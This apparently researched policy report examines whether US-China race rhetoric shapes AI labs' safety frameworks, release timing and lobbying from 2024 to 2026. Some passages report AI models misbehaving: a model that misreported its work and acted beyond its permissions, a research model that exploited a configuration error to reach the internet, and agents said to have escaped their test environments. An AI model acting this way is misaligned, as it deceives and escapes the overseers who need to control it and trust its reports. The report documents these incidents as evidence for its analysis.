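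| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | 2026 score | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
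| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The two editions cover the same six areas, so readers can cautiously compare them. Of the eight companies graded in both, four received a lower grade, three kept the same grade and Meta received a higher one. OpenAI's decline may have been smaller than it looks, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. DeepSeek's decline is harder to dismiss, because its score of 0.47 was well below the 1.0 that corresponds to a D.

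Comparisons with the first edition, from 2024, are less reliable. That edition graded six companies, giving Anthropic a C and the rest D+ or lower, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that by the Winter 2025 edition, five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. Some of the higher grades since 2024 may therefore reflect fuller information rather than safer conduct.

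The index doesn't measure spending either. Its grades combine technical work with governance and transparency, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Outside experts set the grades, but the institute also campaigns for stronger regulation, and its president, Tegmark, is one of the labs' main critics.

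The index still shows differences between companies, such as Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F. Both companies are American, so race framing can't explain this difference unless they respond to it very differently. But like any comparison between labs, the index wouldn't show an effect that lowered every American company's grade.

### Which rivals the labs blame

Labs have also loosened their rules without mentioning competitors. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because testing so often left too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around its safeguards.

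| Lab and date | Change | Reason given | Competition cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Longer interval between full assessments | More thorough tests | Neither kind |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Competitor clause | Another developer may release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Between companies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed from the framework | It does not meet the new criteria | Neither kind |
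| Anthropic, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the security standard | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Neither kind |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Unconditional pause dropped | Other developers may not pause, and regulation is weak | Between companies |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training paused and monitoring added | A break-in and a model's hacking ability | Neither kind |

None of these reasons is competition between countries. In August 2026, the closest OpenAI came to citing it was chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's remark about preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. He was explaining why better safeguards were urgent, and he did not name a country.

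OpenAI cited China throughout its submission on the AI Action Plan, but the competitor clause it wrote a month later refers only to another "developer". This suggests that OpenAI talks about China when it wants something from the government and about other companies when it explains its own rules. The wording isn't conclusive, because "developer" includes Chinese labs and DeepSeek had released R1 three months before the clause appeared. A company also has reason to leave China out of rules that European and Californian regulators will read.

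Race framing may have affected Anthropic's revision less directly, by contributing to the weak regulation that the company gave as its other reason. Anthropic said that it could not hold itself to strict rules while competitors were free to ignore them. A law binding all American labs would have removed much of that problem, and Amodei had said a year earlier that opponents of such laws used China as an argument against them. If that argument kept Congress from acting, race framing helped create the conditions in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even if no one at the company was thinking about China at the time. Establishing this would require evidence that Congress would have passed a safety law without the argument about China, and that Anthropic would then have kept its promise.

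## Release decisions from 2025 to 2026

Release dates show what labs did, beyond the intentions stated in their safety frameworks. From January 2025 to November 2026, labs hurried the release of some models and held back others, under an administration that said America had to win the AI race. OpenAI made most of the decisions that have a detailed public account, so the record is closer to a history of one company than a sample of the industry.

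### Three cases of hurrying

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. The following Monday, technology shares fell sharply, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote, "We will pull up some releases" (BGR, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*, 2025).

Altman's wording suggests that he was responding more to the product than to the politics. He praised what R1 could deliver "for the price" and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor", but did not mention China. He added that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue its research roadmap, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO calls DeepSeek R1 'impressive'*.

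It isn't clear that OpenAI released any model earlier than planned. BGR guessed that Altman meant o3, which OpenAI had already announced. OpenAI released a smaller version, o3-mini, on January 31, but Altman had said in December that it would arrive around the end of January. His promise shows what he wanted customers and investors to hear when a cheap rival appeared, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI tested any model for less time.

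The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on April 11, provided better evidence on testing. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had days to assess new models, down from months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported that the testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources.

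OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work quicker. That may be true of some tests, and GPT-4 is a demanding baseline because it was a much larger step than most later updates. But people who did the testing, and were therefore in a position to know, thought the new schedule was too short. This comes closer than any other evidence on release timing to showing that a lab cut safety work to launch sooner.

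Accounts of the same report differ on which rivals OpenAI had in mind. City AM lists Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), a weaker source, singles out open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. Only TechBriefly's version involves a foreign rival, and even there the pressure comes from a product that customers could download for free. OpenAI had sent the White House its submission on the AI Action Plan, which focused heavily on China, a month earlier, but these accounts do not connect that document with the testers' deadlines.

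In December 2025 OpenAI reacted openly to an American competitor, Google, which had launched Gemini 3 on November 18. At the start of the month Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

OpenAI executives said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, which must be right, since training a frontier model takes longer than ten days. The memo could have moved the launch by days or perhaps weeks, but we can't tell from it whether anyone skipped a test. The day before the launch, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg), so it was at least describing stronger precautions while it hurried.

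The memo about Gemini explains the timing of GPT-5.2's launch much better than the executive order against state AI laws that Trump signed the same day. The order described AI as a race with adversaries, so a researcher who matched releases to political events by date alone would count the launch as evidence that race framing speeds up releases.

### Models that labs held back

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. It gave access to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said it restricted the model because of its skill at hacking, and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and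 web browser. The independent developer Simon Willison judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

Others suspected commercial motives. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) described sceptics who thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone who would want the model. Anthropic replied that safety was its only motive. *Release tension* (2026) pointed out that exclusivity is good marketing, and described an Asian bank whose board summoned its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too.

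A shortage of computing power is the better of the two explanations for holding Mythos back, but a company short of chips could have raised its prices or limited each customer's use without announcing that its product was dangerous. The shortage may also have meant that Anthropic lost little by waiting, because it could not have served the demand. If so, the Mythos decision shows that a lab will hold a model back when it has little to lose, but not what it would do if customers were ready to leave.

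The restriction was compatible with race framing. The launch partners Anthropic named were American, so the policy gave American organisations a head start and kept the model away from Chinese labs. But those partners also maintain software that much of the world uses, and Anthropic could have chosen them for that reason alone.

In June, government intervention, rather than speeches, changed release dates. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, when the government barred foreign nationals from using either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no other way to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners before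 any wider launch, the government's first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials worried that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse the models. Fear of a foreign rival therefore delayed access to American models, whereas critics of race framing usually predict that it will speed up release. An official who fears China can want American labs to build models faster and also want them to keep those models in the United States.

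OpenAI's next delay was its own choice. On August 7, it announced that it would slow work on Astra, the model with possible "Critical" hacking ability, and it voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days later. OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

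OpenAI slowed down despite its commercial rivalry with Anthropic, which carried on, and that rivalry may even have encouraged the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior people in safety and ethics who had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave if the company did not pause. A lab that looks reckless can lose staff to its competitors. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave their boards reason to fear another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

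The slowdown put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of rivals and new open-weight models. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with selected organisations. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos, so labs may copy one another's restrictions as well as their speed.

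### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

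This is the strongest case of restraint in the record. OpenAI gave up the launch of a finished model because of its own test results, even though it had a launch window and competitors were about to release their own models. The Wall Street Journal called such a decision rare.

There are other explanations for the delay. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, while technology companies faced pressure over misuse of their models. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Launching a model with known faults during that pause would have been hard to defend to officials or future shareholders.

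Customers would also notice these faults. An assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a worse product, so OpenAI's commercial and safety interests partly overlapped. The formal models predict the most corner-cutting on precautions that customers never see. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model that misbehaves often, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that behaves well in ordinary use and might, very occasionally, help to cause a disaster.

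OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers waited about two to six weeks past the planned October launch for a new flagship. That wait was shorter than the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, but longer than the whole testing period that some testers described in 2025.

### Different speeds in the same autumn

On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Such counts slightly overstate a company's pace, because it can split one generation of models into several products. Google had also opened one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, only to selected users at first. Even so, Google was speeding up its releases in those weeks while OpenAI said it was slowing its own.

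OpenAI gave its reasons the same day in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires stronger evidence that a model is safe before employees can use it outside research, and again before public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said these requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed. OpenAI also disclosed that the autumn pause had lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

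OpenAI had an interest in describing itself as careful, since it became public the same day that California was suing it over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped their testing environments. But the dates partly support its account, because it had dropped one launch and stopped training for 11 days.

Google and OpenAI heard the same rhetoric from the president and faced the same Chinese competitors, so race framing doesn't explain why Google accelerated while OpenAI slowed. OpenAI's accidents explain the difference better, though not completely, because every major lab had reported security incidents by August. Google may have judged its own incidents less serious, or its managers may have seen an opportunity while OpenAI was busy with repairs. The second explanation would be commercial rivalry, but no public record of Google's reasoning shows which is correct.

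### Open-weight models and the national argument

Labs rarely mention China when they explain an ordinary release. Open-weight models are different, because politicians and companies openly defend them as a way for America to compete. The argument runs as follows:

1. Businesses and researchers build on good models that they can download cheaply and adapt to their own needs.
2. If the best of these models are Chinese, much of the world's software, including America's, will come to depend on Chinese technology.
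3. Replacing a model after a company has built products around it is slow and expensive.
4. American labs should therefore publish strong open-weight models before those habits form.

Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan made a similar case. It called for leading open models "founded on American values" and noted that such models could become global standards. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. They wanted to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models as an alternative.

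The report gives labs a patriotic reason to publish, but its examples suggest a commercial one. Companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. An American lab could want those customers without caring which country wins.

Step 4 also carries a safety risk that the first three steps leave out. A lab can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can strip out its safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on its own computers. Once an American lab publishes a model's parameters, Chinese labs can use them too, so somebody who believes in the race could just as easily argue for keeping the best models closed.

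OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years is the best test of the national argument. Days after the R1 shock, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). The Chinese model had evidently changed his mind or given him an occasion to say what he already thought. OpenAI then planned an open model for early summer and postponed it twice.

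Altman announced the second delay on Friday, July 11, 2025. "We need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas," he wrote in a post quoted by Samaa TV. He added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the work, called the model's abilities "phenomenal" but said OpenAI's bar for an open model was high, according to TechStory.

Both statements are consistent with a real safety concern, since testing matters most when a release is irreversible. But AI News pointed out that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had released a powerful open model at the same time. OpenAI may not have wanted to launch one that looked weak beside it. Analytics Insight also mentions an internal research breakthrough that the team wanted to include, and Meta's attempts to hire OpenAI's researchers. Any of these could have contributed.

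OpenAI published its open models on August 5, more than three weeks after a strong Chinese release that should have made it hurry if race framing had controlled the schedule. The models came out 13 days after the Action Plan, and Altman presented them as an open AI stack created in the United States. The plan can't have caused the release, because OpenAI had intended to make it before the plan existed, but the plan probably did affect how the company described the models.

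### Launches, test results and speeches

| Date | Political rhetoric | Commercial event | Decision | Stated reason | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump calls R1 a "wake-up call" | DeepSeek's cheap R1; shares fall | OpenAI promises earlier releases | A new competitor | Reassurance for investors; launches already planned |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's submission on China, a month earlier | Rivalry with Google, Meta and xAI | OpenAI shortens testing from months to days | Automated tests are quicker | Pressure to launch before rivals |
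| July 2025 | Action Plan appears 12 days later | Moonshot AI's strong open model | OpenAI delays its open-weight model again | More safety tests | Fear of looking weak beside Moonshot |
| December 2025 | Trump's order on state AI laws, on launch day | Google's Gemini 3 | "Code red", then GPT-5.2 | ChatGPT must improve | GPT-5.2 was nearly ready anyway |
| April 2026 | Legal dispute between Anthropic and the administration | Anthropic short of computing power | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Too few chips; marketing |
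| June 2026 | Officials fear misuse by China and Russia | Fable 5 just launched; GPT-5.6 ready | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | Government order and request | None needed |
| August 2026 | Government prepares reviews of new models | Both labs plan to sell shares | OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Departing staff; fear of another break-in |
| September 2026 | White House meeting the next day | Launch planned for October | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding instructions | Public pressure; a poor product |
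| November 2026 | AI executives call for a slowdown | Three leading labs launch within about ten days | Google speeds up; OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI says stricter tests slow it down | Google uses an opening |

On this evidence, releases follow competitors' products and the labs' own test results much more closely than political speeches. In all three cases where a lab hurried, a rival product was the most likely cause, and Altman himself pointed to one in January 2025. When labs chose to hold a model back, they cited something the model could do or had done. No lab in the table cited a speech as its reason. This is weak evidence by itself, since a manager who hurried for patriotic reasons might not say so, but the dates and the commercial events support the same conclusion.

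OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down while politicians talked of a race, which also rules out the strongest form of the critics' claim, that labs can't do so. The table can't rule out a weaker form, that race framing makes labs slow down less than they otherwise would. Without years of it, OpenAI might have held GPT-6 Astra for three months.

In late November OpenAI acknowledged both commercial and national pressures. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses", and grants that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But the company described the disadvantage of its pause as competitive, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and argued for common rules by saying that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

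### What a proper event study would need

An event study compares what happens just after a dated event with what would have been expected without it. Economists often use the method on share prices, which give them an observation every trading day, but there are only a few dozen frontier releases a year. The table above can't substitute for an event study because it includes only cases that made the news, so it would miss a launch that a lab quietly brought forward by a week.

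A researcher would first need a list of every frontier lab's releases over several years, along with each planned launch date. The outcomes would be the gap between the planned and actual dates and the share of planned safety tests that the lab had finished. Planned dates rarely become public. Journalists learned of the October plan for GPT-6.1 Astra, but for most models only the labs have the schedules.

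Speeches on a fixed calendar, such as the State of the Union address, are better to study than Trump's remark about R1, because their timing doesn't depend on a competitor's launch. Trump was responding to R1, so any hurry that followed his remark could be due to R1 itself. The researcher should also score how strongly each speech uses race framing before looking at any release dates.

Even then, there are few releases to count. Suppose a lab releases 12 models in a year, and a third of days fall within a week after a prominent race speech. If speeches have no effect, about four releases will fall in those periods. But six or more will do so by chance about 18% of the time, and a researcher would need at least eight to meet the usual 5% significance threshold. Pooling several labs would help less than it seems to, because labs react to one another.

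To separate the effect of race rhetoric from that of competition, the study would have to compare how labs respond to similar competitor releases in politically quiet months and in months full of race talk. If labs launched an average of five days early after a competitor's release in quiet months and nine days early in months full of race talk, the rhetoric might account for the extra four days. But the difference could also come from the releases themselves, because politicians talk most about the race when a competitor has done something impressive, as they did in January 2025.

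The method also can't detect a slow effect. If years of race framing have changed how managers think about delay, the weeks after a speech will look like any other weeks.

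## Lobbying records

Labs rarely publish planned release dates, but they leave a long public record of what they want from governments. Because race talk is part of the lobbying, the useful questions are whether companies' requests changed as the rhetoric spread and whether officials granted any of them out of concern about China.

### OpenAI's five requests

OpenAI sent the White House its submission on the AI Action Plan on March 13, 2025. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead was narrowing. He made five groups of requests and supported each with a separate argument about China.

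| Request | Main terms | Argument about China | OpenAI's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | A voluntary federal partnership that shields companies from state rules on frontier models | States can enforce their laws more easily against American labs than Chinese ones | Fewer rules and less liability |
| Export controls | Keep American AI from China, but let many more countries buy it freely | Other countries will otherwise build on Chinese AI | A larger foreign market |
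| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | Chinese labs will use the same works anyway | Free training data and a defence in court |
| Infrastructure | Tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centres and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by Beijing | Cheaper computing power |
| Government adoption | Faster security approval and federal money for custom national-security models | China has ambitious targets for using AI in government | Federal contracts |

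OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to make every one of these requests even without a Chinese rival. Some of them also have merit apart from the China argument. For example, Lehane complained that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial standard, and that there is no clear evidence the federal process protects government data any better. If he was right, the government should speed up approval regardless of competition with China.

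He used his strongest language about copyright. If Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." Authors and news publishers were suing OpenAI at the time. His argument supports giving American labs access to the data, but not necessarily for free, because the labs could pay for licences or the government could help them pay.

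The request for preemption matters most for safety. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had proposed that year, and offered a federal partnership as relief from them. The government would test models on its own secure premises, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies that joined would get protection from state rules on frontier-model security, such as California's SB 1047. Joining would be "purely voluntary", and Lehane proposed no safety test that members would have to pass before releasing a model.

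This was a change for OpenAI. In May 2023 Sam Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Critics of race framing predict this kind of change, but the timing isn't clear evidence that the rhetoric caused it. OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before Trump's election and before DeepSeek released R1, and by then it had a much larger business to protect than in 2023.

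Anthropic's requests changed in the opposite direction. In 2025 the company supported laws that make labs disclose their safety procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the following year, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing and government authority to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He said the hacking ability of Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable. By November 2026 OpenAI was also arguing for common safety rules, after its models had broken out of their test environments. Race rhetoric continued throughout, so accidents and new capabilities explain these later requests better than race framing does.

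### The same premise in other submissions

Just Security reported that submissions on the Action Plan shared several themes, including energy, preemption and export controls. American Action Forum found that most commenters wanted targeted export controls. But companies that raised the same themes often wanted different policies.

Abiri quotes Google describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Google asked for preemption and broader copyright exceptions, but complained that export rules burdened American cloud companies. Meta argued that America needed open-weight models to beat China. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wanted preemption and rules that target harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, better security at the labs and government testing, and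 did not ask for preemption.

Each company's plan for beating China suited its own business. Meta published open-weight models, Google sold cloud computing abroad, and Andreessen Horowitz owned stakes in companies that would have to follow any new rules. Anthropic is a partial exception because it asked for government tests that its own models would have to undergo, as well as chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors.

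### Chips for China

The dispute over export controls is the clearest case of companies using the same premise to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, both say they want America to stay ahead of China.

Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, every advanced chip sold to China strengthens a dangerous opponent. He credits existing export controls with much of America's lead and supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tightening them.

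Transformer reports that Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States keeps customers and influence over how the technology develops if Chinese companies run their AI on American chips, and that cutting them off gives China more reason to build its own.

These positions depend on different ideas of winning. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage should want to deny China chips. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, like electricity, has more reason to sell chips to China. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The positions also match the companies' commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese labs.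 OpenAI, which wanted customers in more countries, asked the government to keep the ban on China and remove limits on computing power elsewhere.

The White House later reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's lobbying budget had grown sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The China argument can't explain why Nvidia won, because Anthropic used it too. The money alone isn't a convincing explanation either, since Sacks already agreed with Nvidia about how America should compete.

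### Advertisements and state laws

Companies also took the China argument to the public. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement for Scale AI included a scannable code linking to a letter with a five-point plan to win the race. That year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

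Advertisements like these don't show whether anyone acted on them. What happened to the laws they opposed is better evidence.

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

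In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He worried about restricting innovation and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention China. He may have had reasons he didn't give, but losing companies to other states would have been a more immediate worry for him than losing a race to China. The bill also had critics who took its aims seriously. Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about it.

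A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Trump had published "Winning the Race" two months earlier, so the China argument was at least as prominent as in 2024, but it did not stop the law.

SB 53 required less than SB 1047, and the China argument may be part of the reason. Amodei explains the choice to start with disclosure differently. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was not yet clear what form the worst risks would take, so detailed safety rules might have forced companies to do useless work while missing the real dangers. If companies first disclosed their procedures and test results, legislators could use what they learned to write stricter rules later.

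New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, then signed it days after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026. Anthropic supported all three laws. Fear of China may have made some legislators more cautious about them, but it did not stop any of the three from passing.

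### Preemption in Congress

The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is an even clearer test, because its supporters had cited the race with China to argue for it. The House passed the moratorium as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it.

The vote overstates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. But the moratorium failed in a Republican-controlled Senate, under a Republican president who wanted lighter AI rules. Some Republicans joined Democrats in wanting to keep state laws that protected children online and stopped AI from imitating artists, and the China argument didn't persuade them to give those laws up.

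Supporters of the moratorium were soon planning another attempt, according to the Brennan Center (2025). Trump's December 2025 order told federal officials to challenge state laws in court and use federal funding to pressure states, but an order can't do everything the moratorium would have done. Lehane had already written in OpenAI's March submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress."

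*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that Trump was still pushing for preemption in August 2026. Democrats won control of Congress in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The new majority could still agree to override state laws in exchange for national safety rules. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) expected Democrats to seek bipartisan AI legislation and thought technology companies might have little influence over it.

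### Super PACs and the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate that spending with candidates. Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies and investors became major donors to super PACs on both sides of the debate over regulation.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national set of rules. In its mission statement, it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Its leaders present rapid development and light regulation as crucial to the race (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest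 donors (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

Public First, a rival network to Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election spending, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Leading the Future started with more money than Public First.

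Totals for the AI industry's political money differ depending on whether they count money raised or money spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies and their leading executives and investors at more than $180 million, including money raised by groups that hide their donors. Stan counts only spending on congressional races and reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Neither figure shows how much Meta spent through its own two super PACs, which focus on California's AI policy and on candidates for state office.

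The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also wanted AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

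After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

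Super PACs can make their results look better by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future imitated. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Candidates supported by the crypto and AI networks lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

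These results are a poor test of race framing, because many voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. They do show that a well-funded group whose mission statement includes beating China could not rely on winning elections. Even before the vote, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What lobbying disclosures leave out

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. In total, companies paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount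 on Lobbying* (2026).

The labs still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, while Meta spent nearly $6 million, according to Issue One. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter. Much of what these larger companies lobby for has nothing to do with frontier models, so their totals are weak evidence about AI safety.

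Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but not what they argued or which side they took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy for the second quarter of 2026. That list doesn't show how often its lobbyists mentioned China. Anthropic outspent OpenAI that quarter while asking for stricter regulation, so more lobbying doesn't necessarily mean that a lab wants fewer rules.

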